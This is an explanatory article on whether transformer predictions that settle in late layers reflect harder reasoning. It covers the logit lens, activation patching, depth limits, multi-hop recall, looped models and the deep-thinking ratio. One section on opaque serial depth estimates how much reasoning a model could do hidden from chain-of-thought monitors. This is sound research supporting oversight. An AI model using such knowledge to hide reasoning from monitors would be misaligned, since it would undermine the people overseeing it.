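# Does computation in later layers mean deeper reasoning in language models?

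## Layers, intermediate readouts and three meanings of "deeper"

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of similar processing blocks, called layers. Researchers who examine the numbers passed between layers find that some next-token predictions take shape early in the stack and others only near its end. Late activity is not necessarily a sign that the model is thinking more deeply or working on something hard.

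Several practical choices depend on whether that reading is right. Engineers who want models that are cheaper to run look for layers they can remove. Some researchers choose among several answers by checking how late in the layers the predictions behind each one formed. Anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning needs to know how much reasoning it can do across its layers without writing it down. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the experiments need access to the model's internal states.

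### One token's path through the stack

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model with 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model first looks up each token in an embedding table, which turns it into a vector of 2,880 numbers. At this stage the vector for "in" encodes little beyond the word itself and doesn't depend on the mention of the Eiffel Tower.

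Each layer then does two things. Its attention part brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and this is the only place where tokens exchange information. Its feed-forward part (often called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update of the same width, and the layer adds that update to what is already there. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the layer out in a form that comes to this:

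a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after l layers have run, so h(0) is the embedding. The next layer's attention part produces a(l), and the same layer's feed-forward part produces m(l). Norm rescales a copy of the vector to a standard size before each part uses it, and leaves the stored vector alone. (Attention also takes in the vectors of the earlier tokens, which the notation here leaves out.)

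After the last layer, number L, the model normalises h(L) once more and multiplies it by a fixed unembedding matrix, W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, ideally with most of the probability on "Paris". The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again from the embedding for the next one.

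The running vector h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers communicate only by reading from it and adding to it. Applying the update rule over and over gives

h(L) = h(0) + [a(0) + m(0)] + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(L−1) + m(L−1)]

so the final vector is the embedding plus everything that every layer has added. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until some other layer cancels it. Layer 30 can therefore use what layer 3 wrote as directly as what layer 29 wrote. A stack of layers looks like an assembly line, with each station working on the product of the one before, but the arithmetic does not force it to behave like one.

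### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Because the residual stream has the same width all the way up, nothing stops an observer from applying the model's output step too early. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist tried this on the GPT-2 model in 2020 and named the technique the logit lens. Its formula is the ordinary output step with h(l) in place of h(L):

p(l) = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l)))

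Each layer's result p(l) is a full probability distribution over the vocabulary. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows that the true output depends on h(l) plus the sum of all later updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. The lens therefore shows which token the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. In a real run they do add something, and the information in h(l) may be in a form that the output step cannot pick up, which is one reason the lens works poorly on some models.

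Reading every layer in turn gives a trajectory of the model's predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes a twelve-layer model that receives the sequence A B C A B, whose pattern continues with C. The lens might show C entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and climbing to first place only at layer 12.

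The settling depth of a token is the first layer at which the logit-lens prediction is close enough to the final one, and the researcher chooses the threshold for "close enough". In the example above, the prediction settled halfway up if C only has to rank in the top twenty, but at the very top if C has to rank first. Two studies can therefore report different settling depths for the same token in the same model without either being wrong.

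### Skipping, early exit and patching

The logit lens only reads. Other methods change the computation and look at what happens to the output.

Layer skipping bypasses one or more layers, passing their input on unchanged. For a skipped layer s, Csordás and colleagues set h(s+1) equal to h(s), run the rest of the model, and compare the later layers' updates and the output probabilities with those of a normal run. A large change means that later layers or the output relied on the skipped layer. Skipping lets the later layers respond to the change, whereas the logit lens discards all layers after the one it reads.

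Early exit stops at an intermediate layer and produces the token from there, usually once the prediction is confident enough. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method depends on "easy tokens", whose predictions stabilise early, and finds fewer opportunities to use it in newer generations of models. Early exit also causes a problem for later tokens, because attention in the upper layers uses results stored for earlier tokens at the same layer. If a token exits at layer 10, those results are missing from the layers above. *River-LLM* (2026) aims to fix this.

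*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some internal activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which the saved run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and the patched run uses "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter replaces the vector at one layer and one token position in the Colosseum run with the matching vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that vector carried the information that separates the two cases, and if the output stays at "Rome", the information was somewhere else.

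### What "deeper" can mean

People writing about language models shift between three senses of "deeper", and much of the disagreement over late layers comes from treating evidence for one sense as evidence for another.

**Later in the stack** refers only to a layer's position. Layer 27 of 36 has a relative depth of 0.75, whatever it computes. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) treats "layer" as an informal unit that may be hard to apply to new architectures. But in the open-weight models measured there, layer count closely tracks a more rigorous measure of depth, so counting layers is good enough for most purposes.

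A computation can be deeper in the sense that it is **built on more earlier steps**. Some computations have to happen in order. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) tests models on short family stories. In one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. If it does this by combining the two relations, it must identify them first. A formal counterpart in complexity theory is circuit depth, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines as the smallest depth of any Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that computes a given function. Circuit depth captures how much work must happen in sequence and places no comparable limit on work done in parallel.

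A layer's position limits this kind of depth. The tenth layer can end a chain of at most ten layers, but the chain may be much shorter because the residual stream lets the layer read the embedding directly. If two layers at relative depths of 0.8 and 0.9 both use only the output of layer 5, neither builds on the other, even though both are late. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) makes the general point that the number of layers determines only what depth is possible, and training determines whether the layers turn it into organised joint computation.

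"Deeper" can mean **more effortful**. This meaning gives the topic most of its appeal and is the hardest to define. In a person, effort shows up as time and strain. The amount of computation spent, which is the obvious equivalent for a machine, does not work as a measure of effort for single tokens in a standard transformer.

### Every token passes through every layer

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and runs all of them for every token. *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models* (2026) says this design "hard-codes a uniform compute budget". Suppose gpt-oss-120b makes one prediction that settles at layer 5 and another that settles at layer 34. Both use all 36 layers. For the first prediction, the remaining 31 layers still run even if they hardly change it, and the model does not reallocate their compute to a harder token.

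Two details of the design might seem to upset this, and neither does:

- The feed-forward part of each gpt-oss-120b layer consists of 128 sub-networks, or experts, of which the model uses four for any given token. Different tokens can therefore pass through different weights. The number of experts is always four, though, and each token uses about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters.

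- Attention costs more as the text grows longer, since there are more earlier tokens to draw on. That extra cost depends on where a token stands in the text, and has nothing to do with the layer at which its prediction settles.

Early exit would reduce the computation for a token whose prediction settles early, but someone has to add it to the model, along with a rule for guessing when to stop. *River-LLM* defines a token's best exit as the shallowest layer whose prediction matches that of the final layer, and nobody can be certain which layer that is until the final layer has run. The real exceptions are models with a different architecture, such as those in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which apply the same block repeatedly. The number of passes can vary from one token to the next, so some tokens can literally take more computation than others.

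A standard model can use more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens, since each new token requires another full pass through the layers. Effort in the sense of computation therefore varies enormously between answers, but hardly at all between neighbouring tokens. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels, and raising the level lengthens the average chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-120b without tools rises from 50.4% correct at the low level to 92.5% at the high level on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, with 24 layers, writes more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem on average, which amounts to at least 480,000 passes through a layer.

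So a claim that one token took more effort than its neighbour must refer to something other than the amount of compute used. It could mean that the prediction kept changing for longer, that the output depends on more layers, or that a longer chain of steps produced it. All three can be measured, at least roughly, and a token can score high on one and low on another. For example, a prediction might switch from "big" to "large" in the last few layers, which probably requires no extra reasoning. Conversely, a model might finish a chain of dependent steps by the middle layers, after which the prediction stays the same.

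### The assumption under test

The assumption is that a model reasons more abstractly or with more effort about a token when its prediction for that token keeps changing into the late layers.

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's predictions reflect "greater thinking" when it keeps revising them in deeper layers. They score the model's answers by the deep-thinking ratio, which is the share of generated tokens that settle in the last part of the layer stack.

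Csordás and colleagues argue that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the current token, using information the first half has gathered.

A third position, argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), is that the concepts a model reasons with appear in a middle band of layers and give way in the final layers to representations tied to the word the model is about to output. The paper's method finds little coherent content in the early layers.

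## Why reasoning in steps needs layers

Suppose a model has to work out one fact and then use it to work out another, all before it produces its next token. The second computation can't begin until the first has written its result into the residual stream, and within a single pass only later parts of the stack can read that result. Attention doesn't change this, because layer 20 sees only what the first 19 layers have written for earlier tokens. Information in a single pass can therefore move up the stack and forwards through the text, but never back down. A chain of dependent steps has to climb, and the number of layers caps its length. (Strictly, each layer offers two places in the chain, since its feed-forward part can use what its attention part has just written.)

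This is the best theoretical reason for linking depth to reasoning, but it is hard to say how many layers a problem needs because a "step" has no fixed size. A layer whose weights link Dallas directly to Austin can skip the intermediate step of Texas. Some chains also take fewer sequential steps when the model works on several parts at once. Combining eight family relations one after another takes seven operations. Combining neighbours in pairs leaves four relations, then two, then one, so it takes only three rounds. Doubling the length of the chain adds one more round.

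### What theory proves about a fixed stack

Complexity theorists study the limit by asking how much depth a problem needs as its input grows. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) examine two problems. The first, graph connectivity, is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another, given a set of points and the links between them. Following a long chain of inferences has the same form. The second, recognising regular languages, means reading a string symbol by symbol while tracking which of a limited number of states it has reached.

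Earlier work had shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and reasonable size, with gates that can count over any number of inputs. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, graph connectivity and some regular languages lie outside TC⁰, so no transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle them at every input length.

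But the limit matters only once inputs are long enough, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that a little extra depth goes far. Their transformer for graph connectivity uses the same doubling trick as the family relations. Let B(k)(i, j) be true if a route of at most 2^k links leads from point i to point j. Then:

B(k+1)(i, j) is true if, for some point m, both B(k)(i, m) and B(k)(m, j) are true.

Each round takes two layers, one to check the pairs of shorter routes and one to search over the midpoints m. A graph with n points needs log₂ n rounds, rounded up, and the design uses 18 more layers to set up the problem and read off the answer:

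layers needed = 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉

With 32 layers this covers graphs of up to 128 points, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion.

Those figures overstate what real models can do. The design needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about 2.1 million for 128 points. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained ordinary transformers on a hard regular-language task, in which the model reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and gives the combined result after each one. For each model size, they recorded the longest list on which the best training run stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers. On their fitted line, going from 6 layers to 24 raises the length from roughly 23 rearrangements to over 300. Extra width is a poor substitute for extra depth when work has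 to happen in order, since making a six-layer model eight times wider raises the length only from about 9 to 30.

Chain of thought gets around the cap by feeding each token the model writes into the first layer of the next pass, which makes a result from the last layer available to the first. A hundred written tokens allow a chain of computation up to a hundred times as long as one pass does. However, only the token's identity is passed on, not the rest of the last layer's vector. A few written steps also don't help much in theory. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input length, whereas repeating layers that many times is enough to solve both problems. In this sense, a layer helps more than a written token, but an ordinary model can write more tokens when a question turns out to be hard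 and can't add layers.

### A two-step question inside one pass

A model can complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" by first identifying Texas and then recalling its capital. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for these two steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made up of 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. By tracing how these features affected one another on this prompt, they found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin".

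Since the stand-in only approximates the model, the researchers tested the result on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

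The swap is the most convincing evidence, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to answer "Sacramento" while the prompt still mentions Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that contributed to the same answer alongside the two-step path. They report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. The Dallas example therefore shows that a production model can chain two steps in one pass, but not how often it does.

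In an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked at where in the stack the two steps happen. They gave six open-weight models questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied vectors from different layers into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what each vector encodes, a technique called Patchscopes. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, on questions it answered correctly, the first step's answer (here John Lennon, read at the word "Imagine") first became readable at layer 7.7 on average. The second step's answer (Yoko Ono, read at the last word of the prompt) first became readable at layer 16.9 on average. All six models showed the same order, but even the second step came around the middle of the stack or earlier, at an average relative depth between 0.38 and 0.51.

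The title refers to the failures. Models often answered a question about each fact correctly but still got the combined question wrong. Biran and colleagues suggested that the first hop sometimes finishes in too late a layer. Each layer has its own weights, so if the model identifies John Lennon only after the layers that store whom he married, the remaining layers may be unable to supply Yoko Ono. To test this, they copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the model from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the word they patched.

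That range is generous because a failure counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and nobody knew in advance which pair to use. On average, the intermediate person appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in the other two, so hopping too late probably explains only some of the failures. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a modified design that lets lower layers use higher-layer results from other positions. The design substantially improved accuracy on multi-hop questions, which fits the explanation that hopping happens too late.

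Newer work suggests that models often fail at two-step reasoning for reasons other than a shortage of layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that ask for a year without asking for the person who links the two facts. Most models stayed close to random guessing. Models began to combine the facts only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, and 500 tokens of unrelated background mostly eliminated this ability. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models combine two known facts reliably when the second step resembles second steps they saw in training, and fail when it doesn't. Modern models should have enough layers for two steps, but the second fact seems not to be stored where the second step can use it.

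### The longest hidden chain

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind, March 2026) proposes a measure of how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable intermediate step. If written tokens count as interpretable and internal vectors don't, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is the depth of a single pass, however much it writes.

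They measure that depth in elementary operations on at most two numbers. Adding up 1,152 numbers, for instance, takes 11 rounds of pairwise addition. Counting this way for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, at their maximum text lengths, gives these upper bounds:

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

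Most of the smallest model's bound of 4,490 comes from arithmetic inside matrix multiplications, so the bound doesn't mean that the model can take 4,490 steps of reasoning. The total also depends on what counts as one operation. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Nathan Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, November 2026) counts any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation and gives a bound of 1,954 for the same 1B model. Comparisons between models make sense only when operations are counted the same way.

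Sheffield and colleagues also give a rough formula for a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of width d and a text of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

With a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer adds 82 to the model's opaque serial depth. Doubling the width raises that to 86, an increase of about 5%, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. This is why opaque serial depth follows layer count so closely in open-weight models.

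DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an exception. Each of its 61 layers runs two long normalisation procedures, which each add about 100 to the count of dependent operations, for a total of about 12,200. Each procedure works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning worth monitoring. Sheffield and colleagues treat the high count as a flaw in their definition. It also shows that a long chain of dependent operations need not involve reasoning.

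All of these figures are limits on capacity. Researchers calculate them by writing down a circuit that computes the same function as the model and measuring its longest path. A shorter circuit may exist, and finding the shortest is generally intractable. Even an exact figure would give only the longest chain the design allows. At a given text length, Gemma 3 27B has the same opaque serial depth whether it completes a nursery rhyme or multiplies two large numbers, so the measure doesn't show how much of that depth either task used.

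### Running the same layers again

Looped (or recurrent-depth) models repeat the same block of layers. This adds depth without adding parameters, and every pass can use the facts stored in the block. If ordinary models fail at reasoning in steps because facts are stored in the wrong layers, looping should help.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. Most of the facts also appeared in two-hop training questions, but 5% appeared only as single facts. A model that ran a block of four layers twice learned to answer two-hop questions built from those held-back facts. An ordinary eight-layer model, with the same depth and the same amount of computation, never got any of them right, however long it was trained. Its internal states showed that it could find the intermediate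 entity but then failed at the second hop. Kohli and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that nothing in training rewarded storing the held-back facts in the upper layers as well.

Running more loops can also let a model reason through more steps. Kohli and colleagues found that extra loops after training let models answer questions with more hops than any they had trained on. Too many loops made the answers worse, which they call overthinking, and this limited how many hops the models could handle. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped model can in principle simulate chain of thought internally.

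*Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines why long chains break down, using small looped models trained on chains of up to 11 steps. In one design, an intermediate result could remain readable after the model could no longer use it. After extra loops, the logit lens still identified the right entity 97% of the time, but a score for how well the model used that result in the next step fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding one fixed direction to the vector raised the score to 0.698. On very long chains, the states degraded and the models rarely recovered from an error.

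Models that answered long chains correctly didn't always follow every step, either. One task repeatedly multiplies a running value by a new number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If the new number is 10, the result depends only on the old value's remainder after division by 5, so a model can ignore everything else about the old value. Liang and colleagues found that some models got long chains of this kind right even though the early intermediate values were barely recoverable from the models' internal states.

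Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A looped model's opaque serial depth grows with the number of loops, so its layer count alone does not indicate how long a hidden chain of reasoning could be.

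### From needing layers to using them

Reasoning steps that depend on earlier ones need successive layers, but it doesn't follow that activity in a late layer is a step of reasoning. Whether models use later layers for harder problems is a separate question that needs its own tests.

An entity's place in the chain of reasoning also doesn't fix the layer at which it becomes readable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops in *Layer-Order Inversion*. On the four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last word of the question. The first intermediate entity became readable only at layer 5.6, at the word for the subject. They didn't see this reversal on two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once and that later attention selects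 among them. The early readout could also be a loose association rather than a finished answer.

Some of the late activity in Biran and colleagues' results does not appear to be a hop. In LLaMA 2 13B, Yoko Ono became readable at about layer 17 of 40. They also looked for the first feed-forward update whose top candidate was the word the model went on to produce. In the correctly answered questions where they found one, it came at layer 33 on average. Judging by Patchscopes, the model had usually completed both hops by then, and the late update was promoting the word for an answer the model already had.

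## The case that late-settling predictions show harder thinking

Chen and colleagues take late changes in a prediction as a sign that the model is doing something harder than putting a known answer into words. Their main evidence is that answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens are more often correct. Their paper came out in February 2026 and appeared at that year's ICML, a major machine-learning conference. In a lay summary for the conference, they compare the layers to the floors of a building, with easy words decided near the bottom and hard ones still changing near the top.

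The paper's opening example is an answer that gpt-oss-120b gave to a graduate-level science question. Predictions for words such as "and" and "is" often came close to their final form at fairly shallow layers. Predictions for tokens after "+" or "=", and for the answers "13" and "(D)", didn't do so until much later layers. After "13" had appeared once, it settled in earlier layers the next time. This fits the idea that late settling reflects computational work, since the model has to calculate the number once and can then copy it. But late settling may also just mark tokens that are hard to predict, whatever the reason.

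### How the deep-thinking ratio works

The deep-thinking ratio (DTR) gives one number for a whole answer. For each generated token t, Chen and colleagues apply the logit lens at every layer l to get a distribution p(t,l). They then measure how far it is from the final distribution p(t,L), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D(t,l) = H(½p(t,L) + ½p(t,l)) − ½H(p(t,L)) − ½H(p(t,l))

H is Shannon entropy, which is higher when a distribution spreads its probability more evenly. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens.

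The settling depth c(t) is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far is no greater than a threshold g:

c(t) = smallest l such that min[D(t,1), …, D(t,l)] ≤ g

A token counts as a deep-thinking token if c(t) is at least ρL, rounded up, where ρ is a chosen fraction of the stack, and DTR is the share of such tokens. The main experiments use g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.85. In a 36-layer model, 0.85 × 36 is 30.6, so the deep zone is layers 31 to 36. (The paper's pseudocode has 1 − ρ in place of ρ, which would start the zone at layer 6 and looks like a slip.)

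Suppose the model ends up practically certain that the next token is "13". The divergence at each layer then depends only on the probability that the lens gives "13" at that layer, however it spreads the rest. The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Layer | Lens probability of "13" | Divergence from final | Running minimum | Running minimum if layer 18 had given "13" 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
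| 18 | 2% | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| 24 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 20% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 31 | 25% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 60% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the probability of "13" climbs steadily, the divergence first drops below 0.5 at layer 32, so this is a deep-thinking token. The only difference in the last column is that the lens gives "13" a probability of 30% at layer 18 before returning to the same steady climb. This sets the settling depth at 18, so the token no longer counts as deep, although its prediction changes just as much from layer 24 onwards. At layer 18 the lens could even give the other 70% to a single rival token, so a prediction can count as settled while a different token is clearly ahead.

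Chen and colleagues introduce the running minimum to enforce a "strict notion of settling", but it doesn't change the result, because the running minimum always first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. DTR therefore records when a prediction first comes close to the final one and ignores whether it later moves away. This fits poorly with a theory about sustained revision, because a prediction that comes close, moves away and returns may well reflect hard thinking.

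*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every later layer. Under that rule, the token in the example settles at layer 32 in both cases.

### The correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants. Six were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at their low, medium and high reasoning levels. The other two were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1-70B, a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning. The questions came from three mathematics competitions (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025) and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

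Each variant answered every question 25 times. For each variant and benchmark, Chen and colleagues sorted the answers by DTR into five equal bins and correlated accuracy with DTR across the bins. They report a mean of 0.687 for the 32 correlations, though the published values average 0.683. Only two were negative, both on AIME 2024: −0.192 for gpt-oss-20b at medium reasoning effort and −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

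Length was a much worse sign of quality. Its mean correlation with accuracy was −0.594, so longer answers tended to be less accurate. The best alternative was self-certainty, with a mean correlation of 0.605. It measures how far the model's output probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary.

DTR has a real but modest lead over these rivals. It beats self-certainty in 20 of the 32 cases, and self-certainty is negative in three cases and DTR in two. Preferring shorter answers would score 0.594 and is also negative in three cases. Chen and colleagues object that flipping the sign on length is an after-the-fact adjustment with no account of computation behind it. That is a fair theoretical point, but it doesn't establish how much of DTR's success comes from the fact that correct answers are often short. Settling that would require comparing answers of similar length, not just comparing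 the measures with each other.

### Five averages and one answer

The correlation of 0.687 is between bin averages, and averaging over many answers removes most of the variation between them. Even if answers with high DTR are right only slightly more often, the five averages can still fall close to a straight line. The published correlations are therefore a poor guide to how well DTR predicts whether a single answer is right.

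Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) define a related measure, collapse depth, in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*. It tracks when the lens distribution becomes confident, whether or not it agrees with the final one. In a 28-layer model, they check every fourth layer and record the first where the entropy is at most 0.25 nats, or the last layer if none qualifies. They divide that layer's number by the total number of layers and average the result over all tokens in the answer.

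Meng and colleagues collected 8,000 answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 16 for each of 500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose steadily with collapse depth, from 0.17 in the lowest bucket to 0.41 in the highest. But for individual answers, the rank correlation between collapse depth and correctness was only about 0.15. The AUC was about 0.6, meaning a randomly chosen correct answer had a greater collapse depth than a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers call this near-chance and attribute its statistical significance to the sample size.

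Collapse depth is a different measure from DTR, which might do better on single answers. But these results show that a measure can have a clear trend across buckets and still predict very weakly for each answer.

Collapse depth is a weak signal on its own, but it can still be useful when many small decisions depend on it. When Meng and colleagues chose among 16 answers by collapse depth alone, accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems was 63.2%, compared with 68.4% when they chose the answer the model gave the highest probability. They then used collapse depth as a tiebreaker in a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and decides whether to keep each change. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.7% on the mathematics problems and from 38.9% to 42.6% on GPQA-Diamond. Adding collapse depth improved accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, with a median gain of about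 four points.

### Choosing answers from their first 50 tokens

Chen and colleagues use DTR similarly in a method called Think@n. The model writes the first 50 tokens of 48 answers to a problem. Think@n keeps the 24 with the highest DTR so far, lets the model finish those, and takes a majority vote. The table compares this with a vote over all 48 answers and with a version that keeps the half with the highest self-certainty.

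| Model and benchmark | Vote over all 48 | Half chosen by self-certainty | Think@n | Tokens per problem, all 48 | Tokens per problem, Think@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (medium), AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 87.3% | 94.7% | 307,600 | 155,400 |
| gpt-oss-120b (medium), AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 93.3% | 235,100 | 121,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b (medium), HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% | 355,600 | 181,900 |
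| gpt-oss-120b (medium), GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 76.0% | 74.7% | 93,500 | 48,800 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 1,073,100 | 537,500 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 950,100 | 482,200 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% | 1,275,700 | 641,400 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 68.2% | 69.7% | 410,600 | 206,800 |

The saving of about half comes from finishing only 24 answers and has little to do with DTR. Selecting by self-certainty saves just as much. A vote over 24 randomly chosen answers would too, and would have been a useful baseline.

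The accuracy figures are better evidence. Think@n equals or beats the full vote in all eight rows. It compares answers to the same question, so easy questions with high DTR can't explain the result. But the gains are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of two points is less than one extra problem. In a separate test in the same paper, the full vote for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025 scores 90.0% instead of 92.7%, which gives some idea of the noise.

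In that separate test, Chen and colleagues varied how much of each answer Think@n reads before choosing. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was 94.7% with 50 tokens, between 92.0% and 92.7% with 100 to 2,000 tokens, and 94.0% with the whole answer. They see this as an advantage because the model can abandon weak answers almost at once.

DTR works no better on the whole answer than on its first 50 tokens, which weakens the claim that it measures effort. The answers averaged about 6,400 tokens, so the first 50 make up less than 1% of the text. In Chen and colleagues' example geometry problem, both the right and the wrong answer open with a remark that the problem needs interpreting and the start of a description of the circles. The hard steps come much later. If DTR worked by detecting effort on those steps, including them should help. The opening might instead reveal something about the approach the model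 is about to take, such as whether it has a definite plan, but nobody has shown what it reveals.

Answer length probably doesn't explain this result, because DTR over the first 50 tokens didn't simply select shorter answers. Think@n used 155,400 tokens per AIME 2025 problem, including 1,200 on the openings of the 24 answers it rejected. The rest comes to about 6,400 tokens for each of the 24 answers it kept, the same as the average over all 48.

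### More reasoning, lower DTR

Chen and colleagues found that raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning level lowered DTR and improved accuracy on both AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond. The weights are the same at every level, and only an instruction in the prompt changes. If DTR measured how hard a model was thinking, turning up the reasoning level should have raised it.

They suggest that the model shifts computation from depth to length. At a high reasoning level, it writes a longer chain of thought in smaller steps, so each token needs less revision but the whole answer gets more computation. They add that longer answers increase the ratio's denominator, and that DTR may not be comparable across models or reasoning levels.

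The first part is plausible, and it fits the earlier point that written tokens let a model chain more steps than a single pass allows. The second part holds only if the added tokens settle late less often than the rest, because otherwise a longer answer wouldn't have a smaller share of late-settling tokens. That difference needs explaining, since padding an answer with predictable words would lower the share just as breaking the problem into easier steps would.

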